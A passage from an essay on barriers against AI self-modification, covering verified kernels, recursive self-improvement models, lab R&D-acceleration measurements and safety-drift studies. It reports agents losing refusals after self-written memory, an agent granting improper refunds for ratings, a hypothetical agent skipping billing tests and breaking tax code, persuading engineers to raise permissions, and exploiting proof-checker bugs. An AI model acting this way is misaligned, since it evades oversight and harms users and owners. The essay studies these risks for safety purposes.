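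Mathematicians had also expected a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that one of them held a five-year grant to write it. Claude's version took 11 days and has 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that pace 13 million lines would have taken 1,300 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because the proofs use different languages and the agents may have written far more lines than they needed.

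In October, the company Axiom published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof, which includes the Feit–Thompson theorem, runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. They also had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published arguments.

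Proofs about software also take less effort than they did, though there is less evidence for this. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that a system combining a language model with older proof tools proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. However, people had already worked out which theorems the kernel needed, which was a large part of the original work.

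A more complete example is xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Researchers used language-model agents to verify it in 102 days, including the time to develop the proof framework, and found 11 bugs. The correctness proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years and did not cover a kernel running on several processor cores at once, as this work did. The 102 days are calendar time, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that verification now takes less effort.

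Writing proofs is unusually well suited to an untrusted AI system, because a separate program checks each step, whoever wrote it. A developer could even ask the coding agent to prove that the barrier that keeps it from modifying itself is sound. The developer would have to trust only the checker and the statement of what the agent proved.

The checker can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described one in Lean. Lean has two ways of evaluating a program, and for a certain piece of text one returned an empty text while the other returned the whole text. Combining the two results proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one. A contradiction like that can be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the bug completely within five days. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms,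 so it doesn't depend on the faulty kind of evaluation. A system trying to get a false proof accepted would have a reason to look for such bugs. Developers can reduce the risk by running the proof through several independently written checkers.

AI makes proofs easier to produce, but it also helps people build AI, so the barrier doesn't necessarily take less effort relative to the system. Easier proofs do weaken the old objection that proving a barrier correct takes too long to be practical.

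### Stating what to prove

According to Anthropic's technical account, the only Lean that people wrote for the Fermat project was a one-line statement of the goal. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and mathematicians agree on what every word of that means.

The goal for a lock takes longer to state, but an engineer can also define it precisely, in terms of bytes, permissions and keys. Whatever the inference program does, the stored weights must stay the same until the server receives a new file with a valid signature.

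Nobody knows how to write a similar statement for "this neural network will never try to modify itself". Whether the network's output amounts to self-modification depends on the output's effects. The sentence "Please raise my limit to 500" has no effect in a short story but may change the agent's permissions if it reaches an engineer. A complete statement would therefore need a mathematical description of the scaffold, the company and the people who read the output. It would also need a definition of self-modification that requires no judgement, and only the narrow definition comes close.

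A statement about what the network wants wouldn't have to describe the outside world, but researchers can't yet say which patterns in billions of weights would count as wanting something. They can prove more modest facts about small networks, for example that brightening a picture by less than a certain amount won't change the label a network gives it, but such facts concern only the network's inputs and outputs.

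Even with a suitable statement to prove, the proof would be difficult. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, 80 per cent of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that remain true whatever the kernel does. The kernel's designers knew why each part was there, and they could change the code when a proof got stuck. Nobody designs a trained model's weights individually, so a proof about them would have no comparable explanation to start from.

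Engineers can avoid the problem by proving properties of the software around the network, without assuming anything about the network itself. A proof that the kernel refuses every unauthorised write holds for any text the model might produce. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most with making a system unable to modify itself, and hardly at all with reducing its tendency to try.

Such a proof covers only the properties it states. The seL4 team acknowledges on its website that the proofs rest on assumptions and that users may expect behaviour the proved properties don't include. According to a keynote abstract from a conference on the kernel (seL4, 2026), the whole system may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proven. At the software company, a proven kernel would stop the coding agent from changing its own permissions, but it would still carry out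 the change if the agent persuaded an engineer to make it.

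## What happens if there is no barrier

AI developers already leave open one route covered by the broad definition by asking their agents to help build successors. A software company leaves another open if it lets its coding agent keep notes that nobody reads. Without a barrier, AI systems could become more capable at an increasing rate. Their behaviour could also drift from what their owners intended, even if they weren't becoming more capable. And safety test results could stop applying to the system in use. Even if the changed system behaved well, its owner would have no evidence that it did.

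### How fast capability could grow

The fear of runaway growth assumes feedback, in which a more capable system is better at finding the next improvement. A simple equation describes this:

dI/dt = cI^r

Here I is the capability of the best AI systems, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and c sets the initial rate. The exponent r determines how strongly current capability affects the rate.

If r is 0, capability doesn't affect the speed of improvement, and people improve the systems at a steady rate. A perfect barrier under the broad definition would have roughly this result. If r is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates, but each doubling takes longer than the one before, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the systems' ability to find them. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and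 I becomes infinite in the equation after a finite time, which is 1/(c(r − 1)) years if I starts at 1.

With a starting value of 1 and c = 0.5, capability develops as follows:

| Years | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 3.9 | 2.95 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |

In the last column, capability becomes infinite after four years. This is impossible in reality, so some limit must make the equation fail earlier. The first row matters more in practice because the four cases differ by less than 20 per cent after one year. Measurement error could easily hide a difference that small, so early data provide little evidence about which case applies.

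In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the strength of the feedback. They assumed that AI does all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed, and estimated q, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Their range for q was 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, r = 2 − 1/q in the equation above, so r ranges from −0.5 to 1.72, with 1.17 in the middle. At 1.17, the example above would take 12 years to reach infinity instead of four. At the low end, progress would slow down as the systems improved.

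The value of r also depends on how one measures capability. If a measure of capability doubles every year, r is 1. If one counts the doublings instead, the count rises by one each year and r is 0, although the systems are the same. Benchmark scores have no natural unit, so nobody can read r directly off a graph of them.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

The fullest measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's benchmark index, progress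 since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but stressed how uncertain the estimate was. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

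Outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. The index may also exaggerate the gain, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

A new technique can also speed up progress without any AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with earlier models. On three of its four measures, a separate trend for reasoning models, roughly two to three times as steep, fit the data best, while the fourth showed no acceleration. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025.

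OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the software that serves models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise could be due to researchers becoming better at choosing what to delegate.

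In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His interview remark is weaker evidence than the index, though he may have had newer models in mind.

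People still direct this work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's researchers remain in control and use the models mostly as assistants. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

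OpenAI's researchers credited people with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher's main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

The improvement therefore comes from one generation of models helping people build the next. No model in these reports rewrote its own weights, so locking a finished model's weights would not have slowed the improvement. To slow it, a barrier would have to restrict what developers ask their agents to do, as Anthropic's two-week wait does.

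Some observers expect the process to run without people soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this finding. An exponent below 1 could also produce one year of doubled speed, as could a one-time gain from researchers learning to use new tools.

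### How behaviour drifts

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they change themselves to get better at a task. They looked at changes in memory, workflow, tools and weights. For memory and workflow, they used RedCode-Gen, a test that asks for harmful code:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
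| Memory of a coding agent | Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow of a group of agents | Refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow of a group of agents | Produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In the memory experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through the software problems in SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then put these strategies in its prompt and repeated the safety test. The model's weights stayed the same.

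In the workflow experiment, a search program rearranged the steps of a coding system 20 times to raise its score on ordinary programming problems. The highest-scoring arrangement makes three separate attempts and has a model choose among them. On harmful requests, the model tended to choose detailed answers. It chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation of doing so. The arrangement itself looks harmless, and engineers often use similar ones.

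Drift can also be sudden. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its safety results stayed about the same until round 60, when they collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. It acquired this new policy much as the small program with the table did after somebody typed "set refund approved", but nobody intended the agent's change.

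Shao and colleagues found that when models changed their weights by training on programming tasks they had set themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, even if the training data contained nothing harmful. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

These results show that such drift happens, but they probably overstate how much of it comes from self-modification. The memory experiment compared a prompt full of coding advice with a prompt that had none, so any long prompt about getting code to work may have caused some of the loss. For many of the tests of customer-facing agents, the researchers wrote the past experiences by hand. They also found that agents used self-made tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. This figure is worrying, but it doesn't measure a change, because the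 same models might write equally insecure code for a single use. An agent can also change for the better, like the one in Weco's experiment whose reward-hacking rate fell.

Simple countermeasures recovered part of the loss. An instruction to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Further safety training on one of the self-trained models raised its share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

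### When a better score makes learning worse

A system that modifies itself has to judge each change on limited evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that such a system can choose changes that each look like an improvement and end up unable to learn reliably. They use the term "utility–learning tension" for this conflict between raising the system's score and keeping it able to learn.

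In their example, a program learns to sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can switch groups only once along the line. One of degree 9 has ten coefficients, enough to reproduce any grouping of ten numbers, even a random one. If the program has seen only ten examples, a perfect score at degree 9 therefore doesn't show how well it will sort the next number. Yet every increase in the degree can improve the score on those ten examples, so a program that judges itself by that score has a reason to keep raising the degree. A coding agent does much the same if it adds a special case for each visible test until they all pass.

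Statisticians measure this flexibility by the largest number of examples for which a family of rules can reproduce every possible grouping. Call it K, and the number of examples m. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the score on the examples can differ from the score on new cases by about

√(K/m)

With 10,000 examples, a polynomial of degree 10 has K = 11 and an error of about 0.03. At degree 1,000, the error is about 0.32.

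Wang and colleagues prove that a learner keeps its guarantee, whatever the source of the data, if and only if K, measured over all the rules the learner could reach by modifying itself, stays below a fixed limit. Limiting K for each version separately isn't enough, because even if every version contained only one rule, a learner that could switch to any version could still reproduce any grouping.

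They also propose two gates that any change the agent makes must pass. The change must improve the score on separate data by a set margin, and it must keep K below a limit that depends on the amount of data. The second gate is a barrier against one kind of self-modification, but the agent can still change how it learns within the limit.

The theorem concerns guarantees for the worst possible data. Large neural networks can memorise random labels, yet they do well on new examples when trained on real labels, so a system that loses the guarantee may still learn well. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that never changes, which isn't true of a year of bug reports.

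In a second paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) worry that a system could modify itself until corrections have little effect, even though it never aimed to resist them. For example, it might give less and less weight to human feedback because other signals raise its score more.

Wang and colleagues' experiment only weakly supports this. They trained a small classifier up to a fixed limit, let a second copy continue beyond it, and then gave both the same corrective training. Accuracy before the correction was almost identical, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The correction improved the first copy's accuracy by 0.0050 and the second's by 0.0044, but the reported uncertainties, 0.0039 and 0.0033, are several times larger than the difference. Neither copy modified itself, and they call the study a toy illustration. Tětek and colleagues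 derived a purely theoretical worst-case bound on drift.

### When an approval expires

Suppose the software company tests its coding agent on 500 tasks before letting it work on the billing program, and the agent passes. On Tuesday the agent adds a line to its notes: "The billing tests take nine minutes, so skip them for small edits." On Wednesday it makes a small edit without running the tests and breaks the sales tax calculation, an error the tests would have caught.

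The test results were correct, but they described a particular combination of weights, instructions, notes, tools and permissions, which has since changed. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy wouldn't reveal the change, because the weights are still the same. The company could instead hash the whole combination, record the hash with the approval and void the approval whenever the hash changes. This is easy to set up, but the agent would then lose its approval several times a day.

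At $2 per task, a 500-task test run costs $1,000. If thirty agents each add eight notes a day, testing every note separately would take 240 runs and cost $240,000 a day. The company could instead put all proposed notes into one shared file and test it every night for an affordable $1,000. The agents would then get new notes a day later, and if the test failed, somebody would have to find out which of the 240 notes caused it.

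If the scaffold loads different notes for different tasks, even the nightly test covers only one combination of notes. With twenty notes that can each be loaded or left out, there are more than a million combinations. The company can test the common combinations and use the rest only for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

Detecting a small change in a failure rate also takes many tests. If an agent passes 300 tests in a row, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails at fewer than 1 per cent of such tasks. But the company would need to test each version about 2,300 times to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that an edit raised the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent. A collapse like the one at round 60 would be obvious much sooner, provided somebody tested soon after it happened.

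Wang and colleagues argue that a re-test should also check whether the system still responds to correction. An engineer could tell the agent to ask before changing any price, then give it 20 tasks, some involving discounts and taxes, which she hadn't mentioned. If the original version asked in those cases too and the new one asks only about prices, the agent has become harder to correct, even though both versions might pass the ordinary tests. Like the other safeguards, this re-test has to run where the agent can't edit it.

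### Why a barrier might matter less than supposed

The first objection concerns growth. AI research involves more than writing code, and speeding up one part of it leaves the others as bottlenecks. Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools became common, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. In a note from July, METR (2026) estimated what an eightfold increase would mean if researchers had previously spent half their time coding. A standard economic formula gives

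8^0.5 = 2.83

so a researcher would get 2.83 times as much done. If AI speeds up the less important code more, the figure falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

Much of even that gain doesn't carry over into better models. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 or 1.2. Engineering is only part of the labour, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is much higher, so either engineering had sped up a great deal by October or these bottlenecks were weaker than the essay assumed. The bottlenecks could still return, partly because companies can't build chip factories and power stations as fast as they can write software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving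 AI* (2026) notes that as agents take over other tasks, those that resist automation take up a growing share of researchers' work, and that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Such limits make an explosion less likely, but they don't prevent drift. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a page of advice that the coding agent wrote to itself cut its refusals by nearly half.

Another objection is that a misaligned system is dangerous whether or not it modifies itself. The Claude models that broke into outside systems during security tests did so without modifying themselves, so locking their weights would not have stopped them. If a system has the wrong goal and is already capable of great harm, a barrier keeps that goal in place. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this about their own goal-preserving agent. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky supports a similar conclusion.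 He argues that if a system designs new ones against its makers' wishes, they have already lost control of it.

The objection is right that a barrier can't replace alignment, but it is a less convincing reason to go without a barrier, because developers are rarely sure whether a system is aligned. A system that has a hidden fault but doesn't change still has the capabilities its developer tested, and people can study the fault. A system that keeps changing may develop a fault after the tests, or become more capable before anyone finds the fault.

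Barriers also block useful changes. Suppose an update to the billing company's test program changes the format of its results at two in the morning, and the scaffold can no longer read them. An agent with permission to edit its scaffold could fix this in a few minutes. Under the permissions that suit the middle definition, 30 agents wait until an engineer arrives. Security flaws in the scaffold would also go unfixed until then, and a delay of several hours gives attackers time to exploit them. A compromise would be to let the agent apply the repair to a temporary copy that has fewer permissions and expires in the morning.

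If an AI developer banned its systems from working on their successors, it would also stop them from researching how to make those successors safer. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher and might help solve alignment. The company has an interest in this argument because it wants to build such a researcher anyway, but safety research does need many of the same experiments and training runs. A developer could limit its agents to safety research, if it can distinguish that from capabilities research.
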